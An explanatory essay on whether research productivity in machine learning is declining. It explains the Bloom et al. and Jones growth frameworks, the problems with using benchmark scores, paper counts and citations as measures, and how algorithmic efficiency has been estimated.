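# Whether research productivity in machine learning algorithms is declining

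## What does it mean for research productivity to decline?

Research productivity is the amount of progress that a given amount of research produces. Economists have measured it for computer chips, crops, medicines and whole economies, and found that it fell steeply in nearly every case. More recently, researchers have studied it in machine learning, where programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. "Declining" has at least three senses in this literature, and the same figures can show a decline in one sense but not in another.

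Machine learning produces models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. Today a model is usually a large neural network. To train one, developers have a computer work through a body of data and change the numbers little by little until the model does its task well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Developers can get a better model by using more training compute or by finding a better way to train. Algorithmic efficiency measures improvements in how models are trained. It doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same level of performance.

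Research effort is the input to research. Some studies measure it by counting researchers, authors or papers. Others add up spending, or combine labour with the computing power researchers use to test ideas. The choice of measure matters, but "researchers" can stand for all of these in an explanation of the concepts.

### Growth as productivity times researchers

The standard accounting comes from four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth of a technology into two factors:

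growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here is the percentage by which a technology improves each year, divided by the number of researchers. If 100 people improve a technology by 10% a year, and a decade later it takes 200 people to achieve the same 10%, research productivity has halved.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version of the same article (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), they calculated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing the research spending of some thirty chip makers and eleven equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. This number, which represents how many people the money could have hired, rose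 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Narrower and broader measures of the industry's spending gave increases between 8-fold and 26-fold. Chip density meanwhile grew at a steady 35% a year, so research productivity must have fallen by the same factor that the number of researchers rose, or 6.8% a year.

In this account, chips kept improving at the same rate, and research productivity fell entirely because the number of researchers rose. Had research productivity stayed constant, 18 times the researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate. Many models of economic growth assume constant research productivity. Bloom and his co-authors tested that assumption and found that it also fails for the American economy as a whole. Since the 1930s, US research effort has risen 23-fold, while the growth of total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital)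 has slowed somewhat.

### The Jones equation

The accounting registers a fall in research productivity but is silent on the cause. For that one needs an idea production function, an equation for how research effort and the level already reached determine the rate of progress. The usual choice goes back to a 1995 article by Charles Jones, one of the four economists. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

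(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as transistors per chip or algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and dividing it by A gives the proportional growth rate. I is research effort, and θ is a scaling constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the growth rate rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, twice the researchers raise it by only 41%, because some of them do the same work as others. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder further proportional gains become as A rises. If β is 0, they become no harder. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve, and if β is 0.2, each doubling cuts it by 13%.

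Now suppose that A and I both grow at constant percentage rates, g_A and g_I. The left side of the equation is then g_A, a constant, so the right side must be constant as well. Take its logarithm:

ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I = constant

Each year ln A goes up by g_A and ln I by g_I. For the sum to stay put, the two changes must cancel, so λ g_I = β g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. In steady growth, it is the number of times output doubles for each doubling of effort, which can be calculated by dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and his co-authors call this the naive method because it is exact only when both output and effort grow exponentially, and can mislead otherwise.

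For chips, dividing 35% by 6.8% gives an r of about 5. We can estimate only this ratio from steady growth, not λ and β separately. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, which makes β for chips 0.2. In an appendix they tried a λ of 0.75, which reduced the decline they attribute to harder ideas from 6.8% to 5.1% a year. That makes β about 0.15 and leaves r at about 5.

### Three senses of "declining"

The plainest meaning is that growth per researcher falls, which is what Bloom and his co-authors measured. Another is that ideas get harder to find. In the Jones equation, this means that β is above zero, so past success makes the next proportional gain require more effort. Some writers instead mean that returns are low, with r below 1, so that a doubling of effort goes with less than a doubling of output.

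Growth per researcher can fall even when ideas are not getting harder to find. Dividing the Jones equation by I gives growth per researcher as θ A^(−β) I^(λ−1). This falls as A rises if β is above zero, which means ideas are getting harder to find. It also falls as I rises if λ is below 1, even if β is zero. Suppose a field has a β of 0 and a λ of 0.5, and 100 researchers produce growth of 10% a year. If the field hires 300 more, growth rises to 20%, but growth per researcher halves, purely because people now duplicate each other's work. If the 300 then leave, growth per researcher recovers at once. If the decline had come from a β above zero, their leaving would not make ideas easier to find again.

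Duplication alone cannot explain Moore's law, though. With β at 0 and λ at 0.5, an 18-fold rise in effort would still have made chips improve about four times as fast, but they did not improve any faster. Flat growth alongside rising effort requires either a β above zero or a λ of exactly zero, which would mean the researchers made no difference. A λ of zero seems absurd, but Erdil and colleagues could not statistically exclude it using US economic data.

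The difference between falling growth per researcher and low returns matters more for machine learning. Suppose, hypothetically, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. The growth rate is constant, so growth per researcher halves every two years. After a decade, efficiency has risen about 59,000-fold, but growth per researcher has fallen by 97%, far more steeply than in the chip industry. Returns are still high, because efficiency doubles 1.58 times a year while the number of researchers doubles only 0.5 times a year. Dividing the two gives an r of about 3.2, which means each doubling of the workforce goes with more than three doublings of efficiency.

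Ideas get harder to find in this example. With λ at 1, β is about 0.32, so every ninefold gain in efficiency makes the next proportional gain twice as hard. Efficiency still triples every year because the number of researchers keeps growing. If that number had stayed constant from the start, the Jones equation implies that efficiency would have risen about 115-fold over the ten years and would be growing by about 28% a year by the end.

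The same contrast appears in real data. The next table compares the invented field with two cases from Bloom and colleagues, with their growth rates converted into doubling times.

| Case | Output doubles every | Effort doubles every | Growth per researcher halves every | β, with λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 2 years | 10 years | 10 years | 0.2 | 5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 46 years | 16 years | 13 years | 3.4 | 0.3 |
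| Invented example | 7.6 months | 2 years | 2 years | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Growth per researcher fell faster in chips than in the economy at large, yet chips have much higher returns and the lowest β of all the cases for which the economists estimated one. They attribute this to the growth of research effort. Demand for better chips rose so fast that firms kept adding researchers, which pushed growth per researcher down. A steep fall can therefore be a sign that research in a field has high returns. Machine learning has also drawn in people and money very quickly, so growth per researcher is almost certain to fall there, and the fall is weak evidence about anything beyond that growth in effort.

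For the future course of a technology, r is usually the more informative number. Erdil and his co-authors work through a simple growth model in which the economy's output feeds back into research. Whether growth in it explodes or peters out depends on r together with the returns to capital, and on λ and β only through their ratio. (When AI systems do the research themselves there is a similar feedback, and an r of 1 becomes an important threshold.)

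### Is steady percentage growth a fair yardstick?

All of this assumes that research should deliver proportional growth, and many readers object to that. Clancy's review of the dispute for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, illustrates the objection with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose fairly steadily by 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Annual growth therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. By the economists' measure, ideas got harder to find, but a farmer might reply that they didn't, because the same research effort still added 1.5 bushels every year.

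The objection is more striking with chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which makes chips some 32 million times as dense. The next doubling therefore adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. On the commentary's figures it takes 25 times as many researchers, so each adds over a million times as much density as a predecessor did. By that measure, research productivity has risen. The blog Nintil reworks the chip data and confirms that growth per researcher has fallen, but its author suspects that the problem is in the models. The post quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing inputs.

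Some economists now doubt that even whole economies normally grow exponentially. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) found that total factor productivity rises linearly, by similar amounts each year, across many countries and periods. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports strong evidence for the same pattern in the United States (this is Callum Jones, not the Jones of the equation). Its statistical test favoured linear growth even when starting from the assumption that it was unlikely. However, a contributor to an online forum, in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, points to a critique of the 2022 paper in which exponential curves perform better over longer periods.

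Growth economists say research productivity is declining when a constant research effort can no longer keep technology growing by a constant percentage. As Clancy explains, this standard comes from economic models rather than from a belief that progress is naturally exponential. In those models, living standards grow by a constant percentage, which requires technology to do the same. Bloom and his co-authors concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title for their paper.

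Their measure of effort also makes it less odd to expect constant percentage growth from a constant number of researchers. It divides research spending by a scientist's wage, so the same number of researchers can have better tools as the economy grows. Clancy imagines an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. That is 1,000 effective researchers in both years. But if half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs 500 actual scientists in each year, and those in 2000 have four times the equipment budget.

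The Jones equation can express both standards. If β is 1 and research effort is constant, A rises by the same absolute amount every year, as corn yields did. An economist who expects steady percentage growth says that ideas get harder to find whenever β is above 0, while a critic who expects steady absolute gains would say so only when β is above 1. When β is between 0 and 1, they agree on the numbers but disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Chips, at 0.2, are in that range. The US economy is at 3.4, so both would say ideas are getting harder to find there. If US productivity has risen along a straight line while research effort multiplied, each researcher adds less even in absolute terms. With λ at 1, β is above 1 exactly when r is below 1, so the critic's idea of decline coincides with low returns.

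Algorithmic efficiency is naturally measured in proportional terms, because halving the compute for a training run halves its compute cost, however much it used before. Other measures of progress in machine learning have no such obvious unit, and the choice of unit affects the answer. A quantity proportional to the square root of efficiency would grow at half the rate, so the r of 3.2 in the invented example would become 1.6 with no change in the research. Erdil and his co-authors suggest choosing a measure of output for which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth, which rules out a test score with a ceiling of 100%.

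## What do benchmark records, publications and citations show?

Machine learning researchers have mostly competed on test scores of that kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a collection of photographs to label, with an agreed scoring method. The best published score at any time is the record, or "state of the art". Because records are public, dated and plentiful, they were the obvious measure of output for anyone who wanted to repeat the economists' calculation in machine learning.

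### Ten times the authors

Tamay Besiroglu made the first direct test in a 2020 dissertation, *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* It compares record results on 93 benchmarks, mostly in computer vision and language, with the number of people publishing in each field. According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, on his site What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu counted how many different people had published on each topic in Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, and on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal. Besiroglu then used a statistical model to estimate how much improvement each researcher produced.

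In computer vision, the number of authors rose about tenfold, but benchmark scores improved no faster than before. Research productivity, meaning the improvement per researcher, must therefore have fallen by about 90%. The same pattern appeared in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

Duplicated work could explain part of the fall in research productivity, but duplication on the scale of the earlier examples would not explain all of it. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that researchers seldom publish methods that failed, so others spend time and computing power trying them again. That would mean a λ below 1. But with λ at 0.5, and β at 0 because ideas are no harder to find, ten times as many authors should have made scores rise about three times as fast, and they did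 not.

A more serious problem is that Besiroglu's two series may not match, because one counts authors across a whole field and the other tracks records on individual benchmarks. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 10 benchmarks, and some years later 10,000 work on 100. Each benchmark has 100 researchers and improves at the same rate in both periods. Dividing that rate by the size of the field shows a 90% fall in productivity, even though nobody has become less productive and ten times as many benchmarks are improving.

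Clancy considers a similar objection for corn and chips, where researchers also pursue goals other than yield and density. The share of corn research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% to explain the figures, which Clancy finds hard to believe. Such a shift is more plausible in machine learning, because researchers take up new benchmarks and drop old ones all the time. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, examined 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks. Only about half had results from three or more dates. The number of benchmarks in vision and language began to rise in 2013. The number with new records grew especially fast in 2017 and 2018, then more slowly, and stagnated in 2020. Researchers spreading their work across more benchmarks could therefore explain some of the apparent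 decline up to 2018, but this explanation is less convincing for later years.

Training compute is another complication, and it probably works in the opposite direction. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, analysed 1,527 papers and found that increases in computing power had been central to better scores. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) adds that competition for records favours results that use a lot of compute and data, and that nobody can easily tell which change produced an improvement. If bigger training runs account for part of the rise in scores, new ideas account for less of it than Besiroglu's calculation assumes. Training compute also grew faster after 2010 than before. Subtracting its contribution would therefore most likely make the decline steeper. (Measuring algorithmic efficiency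 avoids the problem by holding performance fixed.)

### One pair of scores, several growth rates

Even with perfect data on effort, it would be unclear how much progress a higher benchmark score represents, because scores have no natural unit. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of very difficult questions in subjects from chemistry to law. When its makers released it in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 later reached 44.7%.

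Record accuracy rose 3.3-fold. The error rate fell from 86.6% to 55.3%, so its inverse rose only 1.6-fold. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, rose 5.2-fold. If research effort had doubled over the same period, these three measures would give very different returns to that effort. The table also includes an invented pair of scores near the top of the scale.

| Measure of output | 13.4% → 44.7% | r if effort doubled | 90% → 95% | r if effort doubled |
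|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | × 3.3 | 1.7 | × 1.06 | 0.08 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | × 1.6 | 0.6 | × 2 | 1.0 |
| Odds | × 5.2 | 2.4 | × 2.1 | 1.1 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the returns to research look high when measured by accuracy and low when measured by error rate. The opposite is true when scores are near the maximum, where research looks almost useless when measured by accuracy. A plot of accuracy over a benchmark's whole life will therefore nearly always show a collapse in productivity, whatever the researchers did.

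The choice of measure can also affect whether progress appears to be slowing or speeding up. Suppose a later model raises the record from 44.7% to 75%. Accuracy rises 1.7-fold, half the previous factor, but the inverse of the error rate rises 2.2-fold, more than before.

Statisticians often prefer the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, because it has no upper or lower limit. But the log-odds of 13.4% and 44.7% are −1.87 and −0.21, and a percentage change between two negative numbers is meaningless here. One can instead treat the difference, 1.65, as the growth of the odds. This is a reasonable convention, but nothing about machine learning makes doubling the odds equivalent to doubling chip density.

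### Ceilings and faulty questions

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) distinguishes stagnation from saturation. A benchmark stagnates when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. It is saturated when those scores are also near the practical ceiling, the highest score anyone can expect. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when models match human performance, since it may still separate better models from worse ones. In practice, stagnation and saturation are hard to distinguish because few benchmarks come with good estimates of their noise. The distinction matters for research productivity because stagnation well below the ceiling may mean that researchers are running out of ideas, whereas a benchmark at the ceiling can no longer measure progress.

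The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be far below 100% because some of its problems contain errors. The research group Epoch AI reports that the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers and 40% of those in its hardest, and it rescales old scores to account for them. If a perfect solver would get only 60% on a test, a model that goes from 30% to 57% has cut its overall error rate from 70% to 43%, a modest gain. But its score on the questions that can be answered correctly has risen from 50% to 95%, which eliminates nine-tenths of its errors on those questions.

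The same amount of noise also matters more as a benchmark's headroom shrinks, because true improvements become smaller. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) defines headroom as 1 minus the best score and uses it as a rough sign of saturation. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score of 50% by 1.6 points, which is 3% of the remaining errors. It moves a score of 95% by only 0.7 points, but that is 14% of the remaining errors. Researchers may also report only their best runs, so a record can be partly luck, and lucky results will become more common as more researchers make more attempts.

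Some newer tests have no fixed ceiling. Epoch AI has collected unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check, and it recommends optimisation tasks, in which a model can keep improving on the best human result. Such tests remove one obstacle to measuring growth, but solving an open problem is not a standard unit of progress.

Another remedy is to combine many short-lived benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places benchmarks and models on a common scale, so that progress can be followed for longer than any single test lasts. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its version of such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability gained 6 points a year.

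A combined scale makes such a speed-up easier to see, but it does not supply the growth rate that the Jones equation needs, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, so a gain of 14 points amounted to roughly 10%. If Epoch AI had set the zero 100 points higher, the same gain would have been 38%. The scale can be used to measure points gained per unit of research effort, which is the absolute standard of the critics in the previous section, but not percentage growth.

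### Do the improvements get smaller?

Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, compared each new record with earlier ones. They collected 1,552 record improvements up to November 2021 on 435 benchmarks scored between 0% and 100%, and converted the scores to log-odds. They borrowed their method from speedrunning, where players try to finish a video game as fast as possible and the series of records are much longer.

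In Erdil and Sevilla's fitted model, the typical size of the nth improvement on a benchmark is proportional to n^(−0.57), so the tenth improvement is about a quarter as large as the first. They are confident that machine learning benchmarks show diminishing returns, but less sure about the shape of the decline, because even the longest series contained only 13 improvements. A rival model in which improvements shrink exponentially predicted the next record almost as well, with an average error of 17.3%, compared with 16.9% for their model.

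The exponent also indicates whether records have a limit. They do if it is below −1, because improvements then shrink so fast that their sum is finite, but not if it is above −1. The exponent for speedruns was about −0.93, close to that threshold, as one would expect from players who have nearly perfected a game. For machine learning benchmarks it was −0.57, with no sign of a limit. Erdil and Sevilla inferred that the benchmarks were far from saturated, but expected improvements to shrink faster once scores came close to the lowest achievable error rate. Some well-known tests have since reached that stage, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

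These are diminishing returns per record, and a record is not a unit of research. The data do not include how much work each record took, but the timing of the records gives a hint. Suppose researchers try ideas at random and at a constant rate, and a new record appears whenever an idea beats all earlier ones. Beating a result in the top 10% then takes about 10 attempts. The new record will be around the top 5%, and beating that takes about 20. Erdil and Sevilla prove that, in this model, the waiting time grows in the long run by a factor of about 2.7 with every record.

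Real waiting times between records stayed constant or lengthened slowly, so the simple model of random search at a constant rate is wrong. The model could fit if the number of attempts grew exponentially. Each new record would then need 2.7 times as many attempts as the last, which would mean that ideas were getting harder to find very quickly but the growth of the field had hidden it. Erdil and Sevilla reject this explanation because freely chosen assumptions about the supply of ideas and the rate of attempts can reproduce any series of records, so a good fit proves little. They also fitted a Jones-type equation directly to the speedrunning records, and it fitted poorly. That is a reason for caution about applying it to records in general, although they did not report such a test for machine learning.

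### An index of 8,858 benchmarks

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) built a measure that rises both when scores improve and when researchers make progress on more benchmarks. This addresses the mismatch in Besiroglu's approach. The measure, called the Aggregate State of the Art index, uses 8,858 task-dataset combinations from Papers with Code, a website that collected published results and also supplied Erdil and Sevilla's data.

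Whenever a model beats a record, Douglas and Verstyuk calculate the proportional improvement. They average the improvements made on the same day, giving more weight to benchmarks with many entries. They multiply this average by the number of benchmarks improved that day, divided by the number added in the past year, and compound the results daily. Dividing by the past year's additions keeps long-abandoned benchmarks from permanently lowering the index.

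The choice of units also affects the index. A step from 90% to 95% accuracy counts as an improvement of 5.6% if the benchmark reports accuracy, but 50% if it reports the error rate. Units matter for chess too, which Douglas and Verstyuk track separately. They divide the Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, by 400 and treat the result as a natural logarithm. But 400 Elo points stand for a tenfold change in the odds of winning, so using the odds themselves would have made the growth rate 2.3 times as high.

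They then relate each output to two inputs:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is the output, which may be the index, a benchmark score, or the number of papers or patents per year. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, meaning the output from a given combination of K and L. The exponent α sets how strongly output responds to computing power. For K, they took American investment in computers, divided it by the price of computing power, and allowed for old machines wearing out. For L, they counted Americans employed as computer systems analysts and computer scientists. Both measures cover far more than machine learning, but this does not distort the results as long as machine learning's share stays constant.

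Douglas and Verstyuk derived α from labour's share of the value produced by American companies that sell scientific research and development, rather than choosing it to fit the data. Employees' pay makes up about 80% of that value. Under standard theory, this share equals labour's exponent in a competitive market, which leaves 0.20 for α. The corresponding α for the whole economy is about 0.45.

Computing power doubled about every two years, mainly because it became cheaper. With an α of 0.20, that alone would double output every ten years (2 ÷ 0.20 = 10). The number of papers and patents on artificial intelligence also doubled about every ten years over five decades. This fits the model, but two smoothly rising series often fit each other well, and the model's starting level is chosen separately for each output.

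The benchmark measures grew much faster. The index and chess strength both doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, as did patents from 2012 on. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that artificial intelligence took a growing share of all computing power. They point to the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of chips for machine learning, which rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. An earlier study had found that the compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over the same period. If K grew at that rate, output would double every 2.5 years (0.5 ÷ 0.20), about as fast as the index did.

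### What would a constant A mean?

If A is constant, doubling both computing power and staff doubles the output, no matter how much progress the field has already made. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it could still have declined, because they divide the growth rate of output by the inputs, whereas Douglas and Verstyuk divide the level of output by them.

Suppose the inputs and the index both double every three years. Output per unit of input stays the same, so A is constant. The index keeps growing at the same rate, but the inputs needed to sustain that growth keep doubling. Growth per unit of input therefore halves every three years, a much faster decline than in the chip industry. So productivity in the economists' sense can fall while A stays constant.

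In the Jones equation, r is exactly 1 if output doubles whenever inputs double, and β is also 1 if λ is 1. Ideas are then getting harder to find by the percentage standard but not by the absolute one, as with corn yields.

The two equations also give different results when inputs stop growing. Under the Jones equation with these values, a constant research effort keeps adding the same amount each year. In Douglas and Verstyuk's equation, output depends only on current inputs, so it would stop rising as soon as they did. That makes sense for papers per year, but less so for techniques, which researchers do not forget. Douglas and Verstyuk note that if both inputs fell, the stock of known techniques would not, and the difference would have to appear in their equation as a rise in productivity.

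Moreover, a constant A is something they assume rather than something they find. With computing power doubling every two years, the equation accounts for growth of about 7% a year before any growth in the workforce. The index grew by 23% to 28%. Without a rising share of compute for artificial intelligence, A would have to grow by roughly 16% to 21% a year to fill the gap. Douglas and Verstyuk allow that A might be growing exponentially. Their data cannot separate that possibility from fast growth in unmeasured compute, so whether A rose, fell or stayed level depends on an input nobody in their sources recorded. (Compute for experiments raises the same problem in later studies.)

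### Counting papers

Publication growth rates depend heavily on which papers are counted. Douglas and Verstyuk's ten-year doubling time is for publications that Web of Science classes as artificial intelligence. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* cites a doubling time of about 23 months for the number of machine learning papers posted each month, which exceeded 4,000 by 2023. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, accepted fewer than 100 papers in 1987 and about 4,500 in 2024. That is roughly a 50-fold rise, or a doubling about every six and a half years. An estimate of r that uses papers as output could therefore vary more than fivefold depending only on which collection is used.

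Papers could count as either research effort or research output. Bloom and colleagues used the number of publications on a disease as a measure of research effort and compared it with the years of life saved. Douglas and Verstyuk treat the same kind of count as output. The rapid growth in papers makes productivity look worse if papers measure effort, because the benchmark gains are then spread over more work, and better if they measure output.

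The number of papers per researcher would show whether researchers publish more. The mean number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, so each authorship now represents about a third as much of a paper. Total papers per researcher may still have risen, because one person can appear on many papers. Papers also differ in how much progress they contain. If students must publish more papers to get a job, they can divide the same findings among more papers, which raises productivity by this measure even though the field learns nothing more.

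### Larger teams and longer reference lists

Some researchers look in the papers themselves for signs that research is getting harder. Under the "burden of knowledge" hypothesis, every solved problem adds to what newcomers must learn before they can solve the next one. Newcomers respond by training for longer, specialising and working in larger teams, and their papers draw on more earlier work. If so, growing teams and reference lists would be signs that ideas are becoming harder to find, though they don't provide an estimate of β.

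*Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this reasoning to artificial intelligence. It examines 5,186 technical papers from the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, all from 12 long-standing journals and conferences to avoid comparing venues with different habits. It also examines a separate sample of 1,422 prominent papers posted on arXiv from about 2012 on. Teams and reference lists grew in both samples up to 2023, and faster in the arXiv papers. The author considers this good evidence for a growing burden of knowledge.

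A commenter objected that norms could explain all of it, since universities expect graduate students to publish more and collaboration is one way to do that. The commenter also guessed that the number of papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which by itself would suggest that ideas were becoming easier to find, but had no figures at hand. The author conceded that the original wording was too strong and said the findings only slightly strengthened an expectation that was already fairly strong. That expectation rests partly on patents, where teams have also grown and academic norms matter less.

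The evidence from NeurIPS supports the commenter, at least for references. The average reference list grew from about 11 entries in 1987 to 61 in 2022, then shrank to 56 in 2023 and 55 in 2024. Rangarajan and Krishnan say that nobody has yet established why. The knowledge needed to do machine learning research surely did not shrink in those two years, so the length of a reference list must also depend on other things. The earlier growth, more than fivefold, is too large to dismiss because of a small reversal, but it may simply mean that there were more papers to cite and better tools for finding them.

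Team size is ambiguous for a different reason. A large team may mean that a problem needs several specialists, that it needs a lot of engineering, or that authors now share credit more generously. Only the first explanation reflects the burden of knowledge. The studies of mathematics and economics that inspired the forum post looked at first-time authors, their ages and their specialisation, which helps to separate these explanations. The post's author did not look at these, but calls doing so the obvious next step.

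### Citations and crowded fields

Unlike the other counts, citations may indicate whether a paper mattered to other researchers. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, used them to study how fields change as they grow. For each Web of Science subject and year, they compared the number of papers with how unequally citations were distributed. They also measured how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed from year to year. A stable ranking means the field keeps citing the same classics, its "canon".

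*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* found that few new papers in large fields become highly cited, and those that do rarely get there by gradually gathering attention. New papers are also unlikely to disrupt existing work by replacing it in later papers' citations. The paper suggests that progress in large fields may therefore slow because attention stays on work that is already established.

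This explanation differs from the one in the Jones equation. Good ideas may be as easy to find as ever but go unnoticed because there are so many papers to read. Unnoticed ideas cannot help anyone find the next ones, so real progress could slow. If so, better ways of sorting and reading papers would help more than additional researchers.

Citation measures can show a decline even when progress has not slowed. Suppose that 1% of papers in a field are excellent, and count success as entering the 50 most-cited. When researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, all 10 excellent ones can enter the list. When they publish 10,000, there are 100 excellent papers for 50 places, so at least half must miss out. The share of all papers that can make the list falls from 5% to 0.5%. Because the number of places is fixed, successes per researcher have to fall as the field grows. Such a measure shows how a field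 divides its attention, but it is very weak evidence of how fast the field's methods improve.

Chu and Evans cannot be sure that size is the cause, either. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they acknowledge that the passage of time could explain both patterns. A young field may try many directions until it settles on a productive canon, and that canon may then attract the researchers who make the field large. In that case, stable citations would be a sign of success. Much of machine learning's history fits this description, since the field grew rapidly after it adopted deep neural networks as a common method.

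Machine learning may also suffer less from crowding than other large fields. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on the article, accepts the article's general argument but names deep learning as an exception. Individuals and small laboratories could test the new tools themselves, so they had a reason to adopt whatever worked, even if few people had cited it. Benchmarks also help, because a method that clearly beats the record gets attention even in a year with tens of thousands of papers. These advantages are weaker when a test would cost millions of dollars in computing power, and they do little for theoretical ideas that have no benchmark score.

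## How fast has algorithmic efficiency grown?

Measuring algorithmic efficiency avoids most of the problems with benchmark scores, because researchers fix the score and measure the training compute needed to reach it. But this requires knowing how much compute each model used, which the leading developers rarely publish.

Nearly all the studies measure software progress, which covers every gain in performance at fixed training compute, whether from better algorithms, data or training methods. Many writers call all of it "algorithmic progress", but how much new algorithms contribute is a separate and harder question. The studies estimate a growth rate of output, which researchers can compare with the growth of effort. A growth rate alone cannot show decline in any of the three senses. But if it stayed constant while the field grew, growth per researcher must have fallen, so whether the rate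 has changed matters as well as how high it is.

### Two methods and a conversion

One method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it. Suppose the first model to reach some score took 10^24 operations in 2022, and by 2024 the lowest amount needed was 10^23. The requirement fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. Researchers plot the lowest compute so far against the date and read the rate from the slope, so Anson Ho calls this the "lines on a graph" approach in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a guide to these estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter.

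The other method uses all the models at once. Researchers write an equation for how performance depends on compute and date, and fit it to the data. A simple version is

C = k ln F + b

One method uses the equation C = k ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability on some common scale, F is its training compute, k determines how much capability rises when compute is multiplied, and b represents the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same C with compute that is lower by a factor of e^(Δb/k). This method draws on more data than a line through a few record-holders, but its estimates will be wrong if the equation is wrong. Some versions also assume that software improves at a constant rate, so they can't show whether that rate has changed.

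AI companies are better placed to estimate efficiency gains because they know their own compute and methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses how they calculate their internal figures and illustrates it with invented numbers. In the example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It knows how performance rises with compute under the 2025 methods, so it can work out that those methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. This is an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold (10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25). Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from this kind of calculation. Testing the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale would give a lower figure, 2.5-fold in the example, if some of the new methods help more in larger runs.

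Studies report efficiency growth in different units. If efficiency triples every year, its logarithmic growth rate is ln 3, or 1.10 a year. That is equivalent to log₁₀ 3, or 0.48, orders of magnitude a year. It is also equivalent to log₂ 3, or 1.58, doublings a year, so the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 12 ÷ 1.58 = 7.6 months.

The returns to research effort, r, depend on how many times efficiency doubles for a given growth of effort. A tenfold yearly gain is about 3.3 doublings, compared with 1.6 for a threefold gain, so for the same growth of effort it would only about double the naive estimate of r.

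### Early estimates

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used the first method, with the accuracy of AlexNet as the fixed level. AlexNet is a neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and set off the boom in deep learning. By 2019, developers could match its accuracy with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year.

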